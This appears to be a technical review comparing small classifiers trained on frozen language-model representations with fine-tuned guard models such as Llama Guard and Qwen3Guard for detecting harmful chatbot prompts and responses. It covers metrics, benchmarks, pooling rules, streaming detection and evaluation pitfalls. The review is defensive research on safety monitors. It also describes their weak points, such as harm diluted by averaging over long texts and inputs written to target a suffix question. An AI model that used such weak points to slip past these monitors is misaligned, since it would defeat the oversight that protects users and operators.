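# Frozen embeddings with small classifier heads compared with fine-tuned generative guard models

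## The two kinds of safety classifier and how they are scored

A safety classifier is software that classifies text going into or coming out of an AI system as harmful or not. Harmful text includes weapons instructions, hate speech, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to check both what the user asks (the prompt) and what the chatbot answers (the response), and the surrounding software blocks or logs whatever is flagged.

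Developers build safety classifiers in two main ways. One is to train a language model further until it writes a verdict, such as "unsafe", about a conversation. This produces a generative guard model. The other is to leave a pretrained network, the backbone, unchanged and use the vector (a long list of numbers) that it computes for each text. This vector is called a frozen representation. Developers then train a very small classifier, the head, to tell the vectors of harmful texts from those of benign ones. Since 2024, several studies have reported that such a head catches about as much harm as a guard model hundreds of times its size. The significance of this result depends on what each study compares and how it measures performance.

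### Guard models that write a verdict

Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, is the standard example. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conversations that Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe a system for weaknesses) had labelled. They kept a quarter of the dataset's 13,997 prompts and responses for evaluation.

The model's prompt template has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model processes the prompt in one pass, then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The first token is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", the model then lists the codes of the violated categories on a new line. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger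 in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is classified as safe and the suggestion as unsafe, with the code O3 for criminal planning.

Because "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, an operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1 instead of the written answer. The categories are part of the input, so an operator can also edit the policy without retraining. To train the model for this, Inan and colleagues deleted random unviolated categories from some templates. From others, they deleted every violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to classify using only the categories in its input.

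Llama Guard 3 keeps the scheme with 14 categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse). Some software built around it discards the score. For example, the wrapper described in Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation searches the generated text for "unsafe", extracts the category codes and returns no number, so users cannot make the guard stricter or more lenient by moving a threshold.

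Other guards produce different outputs. WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), built on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. It does not name a category of harm. WildGuard labels refusal separately because a harmless response may or may not be a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a refusal and a correct answer are both harmless, but only the correct answer is useful.

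ShieldGemma takes one policy per call. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, trained Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates, say, the hate speech rule. The score compares the probabilities of the two tokens:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The full formula also has a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and a constant that pulls the score towards one half, but the team kept both neutral for its reported results. The team bases its overall verdict on the highest score across all harm types, so checking six types takes six calls.

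*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a guard model that adds a "controversial" verdict between "safe" and "unsafe". The generative version writes one of these verdicts, then a category, and for responses also writes whether the assistant refused. To find controversial examples, the team trained two models on one half of its data, one with a surplus of safe examples and the other with a surplus of unsafe ones, and ran both on the other half. It labelled an example "controversial" when the two models gave different verdicts. An operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

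### Classifiers on frozen vectors

Before a language model writes anything, it computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each hidden state has 4,096 entries. A generative guard converts the last token's hidden state from the final layer into probabilities for the next token, but a classifier can also take that hidden state directly as input.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) use a simple version of this method. They run each labelled prompt through a frozen Llama 3.1 8B and store the last token's vector from the final layer. Then they train a six-layer neural network on the stored vectors to output "harmful" or "benign". This head has 12.6 million parameters by their count (the layer sizes they list add up to about 13.9 million), under 0.2% of the backbone's size. A linear probe is even smaller, with 4,097 parameters.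 It multiplies each of the vector's 4,096 entries by a learned weight, adds the results and a learned constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Using the last token's vector is one of several pooling rules; another is averaging the vectors of all tokens.

The vector can come from three places, and they differ a good deal in what they cost and who can use them.

A text-embedding model is a network trained, usually for search, to turn each text into one vector, with texts of similar meaning getting vectors that are close together. Many of these models are small, and some are available only as a paid service. The operator doesn't need access to the chatbot's internals but does have to run, or pay for, an extra model.

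Classifying the hidden states of the protected model, meaning the chatbot itself, requires almost no computation beyond running the head, because the chatbot already computes those states to answer. However, an ordinary API returns only text, so people who use a chatbot that way can't access its hidden states. A head trained on one model's hidden states also works only with that model.

The remaining option is to run a separate language model only for its hidden states. An operator with a closed chatbot might pass every prompt through an open 8-billion-parameter model and take a vector from it. This requires a full pass over the text but no decoding, and it lets the operator choose the backbone, which could be an existing guard model.

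Benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier head uses embeddings from the model it protects or from a separate one. Khatri and colleagues present their head as a monitor for the model that is answering, but they tested it on public datasets, and its F1 scores would be the same if Llama ran alongside a different chatbot. That setup would cost more because the operator would have to run both models, so a study's claim of negligible cost applies only to operators who already run the backbone it used.

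### Between frozen and fully trained

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the backbone. A head on a frozen representation changes none. There are useful positions in between.

One option is to retrain only the backbone's last layer together with a head. The layers below stay fixed, so a chatbot and its classifier can share most of their computation and need separate copies of only the last layer.

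Another method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, two thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 entries in total. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) attaches such matrices and a linear head to a chat model. On Llama 3 8B, its guard for one benchmark added 3.4 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for a separate, fully fine-tuned guard built on Llama 2 7B. The software switches the added matrices on to judge a text and off to chat, so the chatbot's answers don't change. But the added matrices change the hidden states, so the text has to go through the backbone a second time to be judged, whereas a head on unchanged hidden states needs no second pass.

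Developers can choose how much of the backbone to train independently of the form of the verdict. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) made a generative guard from Llama 3.1 8B with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard writes no text. Instead, heads on the last hidden state score each token of a response as it arrives. The Qwen Team does not specify whether the backbone stayed frozen during training. Comparing a linear probe with Llama Guard therefore changes both the amount of training and the form of the output, and nearly always the training data too.

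### What the scores measure

A classifier that outputs a numerical score flags an input when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. The two rates at a given threshold are its operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its classifier has a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

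The 0.1% is not an extreme assumption. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 0.04% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's users involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats.

Most papers on guard models report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). It is high only when both are high. Because precision depends on how common harm is, F1 does too. The classifier in the example gets very different marks on different data without changing at all:

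| Share of harmful inputs | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 7.1% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 15.1% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for the unsafe class and the F1 for the safe class. In the last row of the table, the safe class has an F1 above 99%, which raises macro-F1 to about 57%. An F1 from one paper therefore cannot be compared with a macro-F1 from another.

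AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It is also the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. A busy service can use only the part of that curve with false-positive rates below 1%, which contributes at most 0.01 to the total area. Two classifiers with nearly equal AUROC can therefore differ greatly in that range. Some guard papers, including those on Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, instead report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. AUPRC emphasizes the harmful class but, like F1, changes with the share of harmful inputs. The true-positive rate at a stated low false-positive rate is more informative for deployment than any of these metrics.

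### The recurring benchmarks

Six datasets turn up again and again in this literature.

- ToxicChat holds 10,166 real user prompts from the public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 7.1% of them toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick the chatbot out of its rules.
- OpenAI Moderation, which Markov and colleagues released, has 1,680 texts with labels for eight categories. They come from web pages and model output, so they do not look much like chat prompts. About 31% count as harmful.
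- Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 samples, split about evenly between lone prompts and prompt–response pairs, with 12 core and 9 finer categories. People labelled whole dialogues; where they voted "unsafe", three language models decided by majority whether the response itself was harmful. A column headed just "Aegis" usually refers to the older first version, with 359 test prompts.
- WildGuardMix has about 87,000 training examples, most of them synthetic, and a test set with human labels in which some 46% of prompts are harmful. It is heavy on jailbreaks, including harmless prompts in jailbreak style.
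- BeaverTails consists of questions with answers from the model Alpaca 7B, which people labelled under 14 harm categories. The label concerns the answer.
- XSTest collects safe prompts that look unsafe on the surface. Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, designed it to catch chatbots that refuse too much, and guard developers use it to measure false positives. Rao and colleagues added responses to make XSTest-Resp, which many papers also list as "XSTest". Their text gives 368 harmful and 78 benign responses, their table the reverse.

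Each dataset follows its own policy on what counts as harmful, and these policies conflict. Aegis has a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases, which evaluators can count as either safe or harmful. Prompts are harder to label consistently than responses. The Qwen Team suspects that some benchmark designers allow borderline prompts because they assume the chatbot will answer responsibly, while others want those prompts blocked. Classifiers also tend to do best on their own developers' test data. In Inan and colleagues' results, Llama Guard scored 0.945 AUPRC on Meta's test prompts, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. On OpenAI's test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856.

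Qwen3Guard's two modes, which differ only in how they count controversial cases, show how large the effect is. The 8-billion-parameter model scores an F1 of 68.9 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the original Aegis, it scores higher in strict mode, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, using the better mode for each. With the same mode on every benchmark, the model averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard in the same comparison. A real service has to choose its mode without knowing the correct labels, and many claims in this field rest on gaps of about three or four points.

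## Building a classifier on frozen representations

To build such a classifier, a developer first collects labelled texts, then runs the backbone over them once and stores the vectors, chooses a layer and a pooling rule, fits the head, and finally sets the threshold. Because the frozen backbone always produces the same vectors for a given text, the developer can train any number of heads on the stored vectors without running the backbone again.

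### From labelled text to a threshold

The developer first splits the texts into a training set for fitting the head's weights, a validation set for comparing design choices, and a test set for one final measurement.

The labels can come partly from language models. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government technology agency built for local speech, including Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese and Malay. Six people and six language models labelled the same examples. The team kept the three models that agreed best with the people, had them label the whole corpus, and discarded every text the models disagreed on. Discarding these texts worked better than taking a majority vote, but it also removes borderline cases, so the head has few examples to learn from where the policy is least clear.

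Benign texts need to be chosen as carefully as harmful ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) collected benign "hard negatives" for a detector of cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini. One example was a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Without such examples, a head can score well just by detecting that a text is about hacking.

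The developer then runs the backbone over every text, using the same chat template as the live service because each hidden state depends on all the tokens before it. At two bytes per number, a 4,096-entry vector takes 8 kilobytes, and 100,000 of them take 0.8 gigabytes. Storing the vectors for every token at every layer takes far more space. A 500-token text in a 32-layer model needs about 130 megabytes, and 100,000 such texts need 13 terabytes, so it is usually better to pool the vectors before storing them. Hidden states can also reveal what a user wrote, so *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) advises restricting access to stored ones and deleting them early.

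The developer chooses a layer by fitting a quick probe at each one and comparing the probes on the validation set. Middle layers are a common choice, and Kramár's team used one throughout.

The simplest head is the linear probe, usually a logistic regression. For a vector x, its score z and probability p are:

z = w·x + b  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the head means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

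loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where N is the number of training texts and y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a benign one. With fewer texts than parameters (4,097 for a 4,096-entry vector), many settings of the weights usually separate the training data perfectly, and most of them generalise badly. The penalty λ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights times a constant, favours settings with small weights. An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values instead, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The developer picks λ on the validation set.

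The last step is to choose a threshold, and 0.5 is not automatically the right one. If a well-calibrated head trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign texts gives a text a score of 0.5, the text is equally typical of both classes. In traffic where 0.1% of requests are harmful, a text with that score has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

One solution is to fix the false-positive rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's classifiers at the thresholds that flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measuring so low a rate takes a lot of benign text, because 10,000 conversations yield only about 10 flags, with a standard deviation of about 3. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on their validation sets. They gave false positives on ordinary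 traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on hard negatives 2. With these weights, they accepted occasionally blocking users such as security students in order to avoid blocking ordinary traffic.

### LionGuard 2: one head per category

A text-embedding service returns a single vector per text, so a developer who uses one has no layer or pooling rule to choose. LionGuard 2 works this way:

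1. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large converts the text into a vector with 3,072 entries.
2. Two trained layers, common to all the outputs, convert it into a shorter vector.
3. Seven heads take this shorter vector as input. One gives an overall safe-or-unsafe score. The other six cover hatefulness, insults, sexual content, self-harm, violence and other misconduct.

Four of the categories have two levels of severity. Under hatefulness, level 1 is a discriminatory remark and level 2 is hate speech, and whatever reaches level 2 also counts as level 1. The head outputs two probabilities:

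p₁ = P(level 1 or higher)  and  p₂ = P(level 2),  with p₂ ≤ p₁

The correct outputs are (0, 0) for a harmless text, (1, 0) for a discriminatory remark and (1, 1) for hate speech. Mistaking hate speech for a discriminatory remark gets one output wrong, and mistaking it for a harmless text gets both wrong. An ordinary three-way classifier doesn't treat the categories as ordered. The paper gives p₂ ≤ p₁ as a constraint, but its formula doesn't enforce this because it computes the two probabilities separately.

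Tan and colleagues trained all seven heads together on 26,207 texts, giving each head's loss equal weight. The layers above the embedding have 0.85 million parameters and take up 3.2 megabytes. Retraining them takes under two minutes without a GPU.

The separate overall head improves the F1 score, but it can contradict the category heads. Across five benchmarks with 43,075 texts, it flagged 4.2% of texts for which no category head fired, and passed 0.7% for which one did. The team calls the mismatch conservative and concludes that no harmful text gets through, but the 0.7% doesn't support that conclusion. Operators who must explain blocks to users will also have no reason to give for that 4.2%.

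Performance depended heavily on the embedding model. When Tan and colleagues tested the same classifier heads on six embedding models, OpenAI's reached an F1 of 88.1 on a Singlish benchmark and the next best reached 64.2. They suspect that vector length explains the gap, since the other five models return only 1,024 or 1,536 entries.

### Pooling: from many tokens to one score

A developer who works with a language model's hidden states has more to decide, because a 500-token prompt yields 500 vectors at every layer. Here, hₜ is the vector of token t, n is the number of tokens, and sₜ = w·hₜ + b is the score a linear probe gives to that token alone.

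The mean is the plainest rule:

x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Averaging the token vectors reduces the effect of unusual tokens and suits short texts on a single topic. For a linear probe, the score of the averaged vector equals the average of the token scores, so a harmful passage counts only in proportion to its share of the text.

The last-token rule uses the last token's hidden state, x = hₙ. In a typical chat model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last state reflects the entire text. In "how do I kill a Python process", for example, the state at "kill" cannot depend on "Python". But the backbone's training shaped the last state for predicting the next token, and that state varies with how the text ends.

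A suffix question removes some of this variation. The developer appends a fixed question q, such as "Is the request above harmful?", and takes the vector of the question's last token:

x = h₍ₙ₊ₘ₎ for the text followed by q, where m is the number of tokens in q

When a fixed question is added to the end of each text, the final token is the same for every text, and the backbone is about to predict an answer to the question the head has to settle. The drawbacks are that the service must process the extra tokens separately from the chatbot's reply, and a hostile user can write text aimed at the question.

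An exponential moving average scores each token and keeps a running value:

eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁, with e₀ = 0; final score = the largest eₜ

An exponential moving average needs only one stored number, which suits a response that arrives token by token. But it can give earlier tokens very little weight. With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used, the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight.

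Attention weighting learns which tokens to count. A small network first converts each hₜ into a vector yₜ, and then two learned vectors, q and v, determine each token's weight and its value:

score = Σ aₜ (v·yₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·yₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

The developer can use several such pairs and add up their scores. The weights sum to 1, so each extra token reduces the weight on the others. If q·y is 5 higher for one informative token than for all the others, that token gets 60% of the weight in a 100-token text and 0.15% in a 100,000-token text.

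The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of w neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

score = maxₜ (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w

This method requires several suspicious tokens in a row, so a single odd word has little effect. It can miss harm spread thinly over a long text, and the window length w has to be chosen. For its further experiments, Kramár's team chose a version that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens.

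MultiMax takes the single highest-scoring token for each of H learned vectors and adds the results:

score = Σₖ maxₜ (vₖ·yₜ), for k = 1 to H

Length cannot dilute it at all, but one stray token is enough to set it off.

A small example shows how much the rules can differ. A 1,000-token text contains a harmful sentence of 20 tokens. Each harmful token scores +4, every other token scores −2, and the threshold is 0. A second text of the same length is harmless but contains one alarming word that scores +4. For attention weighting, q·y is 3 higher on the tokens that score +4.

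| Pooling rule | Harmful sentence in a long text | Harmless text with one alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.88 (missed) | −1.99 |
| Attention weighting | −0.26 (missed) | −1.88 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 (false alarm) |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 10 | 4.00 | −1.40 |
| MultiMax, one vector | 4.00 | 4.00 (false alarm) |

The mean would catch the harmful sentence only if that sentence made up more than a third of the text. The rolling mean classifies both texts correctly because the harmful sentence is longer than the window. With only three harmful tokens, the rolling mean would score −0.2 and miss them. Every rule that ends by taking a maximum also gives a longer text more chances to cross the threshold by accident, and long benign prompts did trigger several of these rules in the Gemini experiments.

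Developers can train a probe with one pooling rule and deploy it with another. Kramár and colleagues trained some probes with attention weighting and then applied a maximum when classifying. Attention is useful in training because it passes some of the training signal to every token, while a maximum passes it to only one token per learned vector.

### From one layer to all of them

Early designs fixed the layer and the token in advance. *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the last layer's vector at the chatbot's first output token, when it depends on the whole prompt, and again at the last token, when it also depends on the response. A three-layer network classified each vector, so the added computation did not depend on the length of the text. To prepare the head for jailbreaks, the team had Llama 2 rewrite 20% of the unsafe training prompts as jailbreak attempts.

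*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also used the last layer but scored every token. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-layer head had an F1 4.7 points higher on prompts than a single-layer head, and using more than five layers brought no clear gain.

Meyoyan and Del Corro leave both choices to training. Their classifier first combines the token vectors within each layer into one summary per layer, then combines the summaries into a single vector for a linear head. They tried three ways of combining:

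- Pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each entry and has nothing to learn.
- A scoring gate learns one vector w per layer, gives each token the score tanh(w·hₜ), and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. One more gate does the same for the layer summaries. With L layers and d entries per vector, the gates have (L + 2)d parameters, about 92,000 for the 28 layers and 3,072 entries of Llama 3.2 3B.
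- Multi-head self-attention, the mechanism inside the language model itself, lets the vectors influence one another before pooling. To save parameters, it works on vectors shortened to k entries. It has (L + 2) × 4dk parameters, or about 35 million with k = 96.

On ToxicChat the three reached F1 scores of 73.5, 80.5 and 84.5, and they ranked in the same order on two other backbones. The paper attributes the gains more to which parts of the representations the classifier uses than to its size. This is convincing for the gate, which adds very few parameters to pooling, but less so for self-attention, which has over 350 times as many parameters as the gate.

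SIREN takes a different route to the same end. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, select a small part of every layer before they train the final classifier:

1. Run each text through the frozen model and average the token vectors at each layer.
2. At each layer, fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
3. Divide the absolute weights by their sum, rank them, and keep the smallest set that adds up to more than a threshold η. With shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and η = 0.7, the first two entries stay. The authors call the entries that stay "safety neurons".
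4. Give each layer l the weight αₗ = (fₗ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where fₗ is the F1 of its probe on validation data. The best layer gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which removes it altogether. A layer at 0.75, between extremes of 0.70 and 0.79, gets 0.56.
5. Multiply the surviving entries by their layer's weight and join them into one long vector.
6. Train a network with two or three hidden layers on that vector, choosing its size and learning rate in 32 trials with cross-validation.

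On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the classifier has 14 million trainable parameters. The reported average F1 is higher than that of the guards built on the same backbones.

In their ablations, keeping all the entries instead of the best-ranked ones lowered average F1 by 0.7 points on one small backbone and by 0.1 on another, which suggests that selection mostly serves to shorten the vector. On Llama 3.2 1B, η = 0.6 keeps 571 of 32,706 entries and η = 0.9 keeps 4,214. (An appendix gives the share kept as 10–50% for the same range, which doesn't match those counts.) Weighting the layers added 1.3 points on both backbones, but over 40% of that gain came from one of the seven benchmarks, OpenAI Moderation. The final network can also rescale its inputs itself, so the weights give it a starting point more than they add information.

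### Scoring a response token by token

Stopping a harmful answer while it is being streamed requires a score at every token, but the labels cover whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraphs and only one goes on to give weapons instructions. If each token gets its conversation's label, training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

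Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training of a linear probe on Claude. The first is to average the probe's raw scores zₜ over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single high score then has little effect, and only a run of them produces a flag. The second change is to weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

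loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

BCE is the log-loss from the logistic regression above, and σ turns a score into a probability. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

The weighting affects harmful and benign conversations differently. If a harmful conversation has 90 positions scored at −3 followed by 10 at +3, the harmless opening gets only 2% of the total weight, so rating it harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. If a benign conversation has 99 positions at −3 and one at +3, that one position gets 80% of the weight, and training strongly lowers its score. This matches how the system operates, since a single flag cuts off everything after it.

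In deployment, the team replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. They did not try training with the moving average, so the probe runs under a slightly different rule from the one it was trained with. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, either change alone lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together lowered it most. The probe uses the joined states of all layers. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded with this setup, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers.

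Xuan and colleagues had dealt with the same mismatch by correcting the labels. In ShieldHead, each token starts with the label of its sentence. During training, the software keeps one typical vector for each class, a running average over the tokens that the head classifies most confidently, and gradually moves each token's label towards the class whose vector is closer. The label of a word like "the" in an unsafe sentence can therefore move towards "safe". On prompts, token labels improved F1 only when corrected, raising it from 76.7 without token labels to 78.1. Uncorrected labels lowered it to 75.8.

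It is harder to say how accurate the token scores are. The only direct test used 30 prompt–response pairs, on which ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7. But 65% of the tokens in that test are unsafe, so marking every token unsafe would score 78.6.

### Mistakes that inflate the score

Small heads train quickly, so a developer can try every combination of layer and pooling rule, but choosing the best one by its accuracy on the test set overstates how accurate it is. With 32 layers and five pooling rules, there are 160 candidates. On 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If all 160 candidates were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the best score would be about three points too high. Real candidates make many of the same errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

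Careful teams also use test data to make design choices. Tan and colleagues compared embedding models on the benchmarks they later used to report LionGuard 2's performance, and dropped training datasets that lowered test results. Their 24-point lead on Singlish is far too large for this selection to explain. Cunningham and colleagues used the test set to choose the weights for combining a probe with a larger classifier, though equal weights did nearly as well. By contrast, Meyoyan and Del Corro compared about 100 configurations per dataset using only validation data.

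Relying on one random seed can be misleading when the classifier is a small neural network, because each seed can lead to a different solution. Logistic regression with a squared penalty has a single best solution, so the starting point hardly matters. Kramár and colleagues trained every probe design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This typically cut the weighted test error by 0.003 compared with the median seed. The choice of design mattered far more, with a gap of 0.039 between the best design and a mean-pooled linear probe. But the best seed on the test data was often much better than the one chosen by validation, so a team that reported its best test run would overstate its probe's performance. Jiao and colleagues used a single seed, 42, for all of SIREN's experiments, which makes gaps of a few tenths of a point in their ablations hard to interpret.

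Duplicates across the training and test splits let a classifier head score well by memorising rather than generalising. Two nearly identical texts have nearly identical vectors, so a head that has fitted one will classify the other correctly. Exact matching won't find these near-duplicates. Tan's team removed pairs whose embedding similarity was above the 95th percentile, and split training from test texts by date. With jailbreak data, differently disguised versions of the same harmful request should also be kept on the same side of the split.

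Finally, accuracy can be misleading when the label coincides with the source of the text. Wu and colleagues report 99.56% accuracy for Legilimens on a dataset whose unsafe examples all come from BeaverTails and whose safe ones all come from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions. A head can separate those by style alone. Legilimens scored 88.11% on BeaverTails by itself, where safe and unsafe answers share a source.

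## Accuracy against released guard models

Most of the evidence for small heads comes from comparing a newly trained head with guard models as their developers released them. The head usually scores higher, sometimes by more than ten F1 points. But in most of these comparisons, the head was trained on data from the benchmark used for testing and the guard model probably wasn't, which could explain much of the gap.

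### General harm benchmarks

SIREN, the classifier that combines selected entries from every layer, has the best-matched comparison. Jiao and colleagues trained it on four frozen backbones and compared each version with a guard that Meta or Alibaba had fine-tuned from the same backbone. The training data came from seven benchmarks and had 236,528 examples. The test data came from the same seven, including SafeRLHF, a set of labelled answers from the team behind BeaverTails. The macro-F1 scores for the two larger backbones were:

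| Benchmark | SIREN on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard-4B | SIREN on Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.2 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Aegis | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.9 | 67.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.3 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 93.2 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 86.2 |
| BeaverTails | 84.3 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
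| Mean | 86.7 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 77.0 |

On the smaller backbones, SIREN averages 85.6 against 81.7 for Qwen3Guard-0.6B, and 85.7 against 70.7 for Llama Guard 3 1B. Its mean varies by 1.1 points across the four backbones, while the guards' means vary by 12.7, so the size of its lead depends almost entirely on which guard it is compared with. Qwen3Guard scores higher than SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix at both sizes.

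The lead over Qwen3Guard-4B also depends heavily on OpenAI Moderation, which accounts for more than half of it. Without that benchmark, the mean lead falls from 3.3 points to 1.7. SIREN's training data included 1,344 examples from the OpenAI Moderation dataset, exactly 80% of its total.

Jiao and colleagues also tested SIREN on a dataset it had not been trained on. The Qwen Team had given harmful prompts to three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and people had marked the safety violations in the output. SIREN beat the guards on the traces of all three models, by an average of 11.2 points of F1 at the 8-billion-parameter size. Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than chance. This is better evidence for SIREN than the main table, because the head had no training split to learn this dataset's labels from.

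The streaming test is weaker because it used only unsafe traces. To score an unfinished response, SIREN averages the token vectors so far and runs the same classifier on the result. It caught more unsafe traces than the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, both at the end of the unsafe passage and at every later point up to 256 tokens on. But the test measured recall and ignored false positives, so a classifier that flagged every trace at its first token would have got a perfect score. Jiao and colleagues suggest a more lenient threshold early in a trace, where the model may be repeating the user's request, so false alarms are a real possibility.

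Simpler heads also do well on these benchmarks. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports an F1 of 86.9 on WildGuardMix for a linear probe with 5,377 parameters, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The six-layer head that Khatri and colleagues trained on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0.

The 99.1 on WildJailbreak covers only plain prompts. Khatri and colleagues kept about 100,000 of the dataset's 261,000 prompts and left out the adversarial ones, so the score doesn't measure jailbreak detection. They list no guard scores for that set. For Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, they copied the guards' scores from earlier papers, so the guards and the classifier heads may not have been tested on exactly the same items. On Aegis 2.0, their head scores above WildGuard (81.9) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3). On BeaverTails, it scores above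 Llama Guard 2 (71.8) but below WildGuard (84.4), GPT-4 (86.1), MD-Judge (86.7) and BeaverDam (89.9). The dataset's creators trained BeaverDam on BeaverTails itself.

### Local speech and specialised policies

The margins are widest on test data that differ most from what the guards' developers designed for. For example, Tan and colleagues report that LionGuard 2, the Singapore classifier on OpenAI embeddings, reached an F1 of 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, a test set of local speech. The best competing system, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, scored 69.6, and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 55.2. LionGuard 2 also led on Chinese and Malay, with scores of 87.8 and 78.4, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language.

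At least one other model outscores the frozen-embedding classifier on each of the three Tamil test sets. On one of them, Llama Guard 3 scores 87.6 and the classifier scores 71.5. The training data contain almost no text purely in Tamil, so the classifier head had little to learn from.

On general English benchmarks the results are mixed:

- On BeaverTails, LionGuard 2 scores 73.7, between Llama Guard 3 (68.2) and Bedrock (76.4).
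- On OpenAI Moderation it scores 70.5, below all six outside systems. Llama Guard 3 leads with 82.2.
- On SORRY-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests it scores highest, with 73.7 and 100. Both contain only unsafe prompts, so flagging everything would earn 100 on either.

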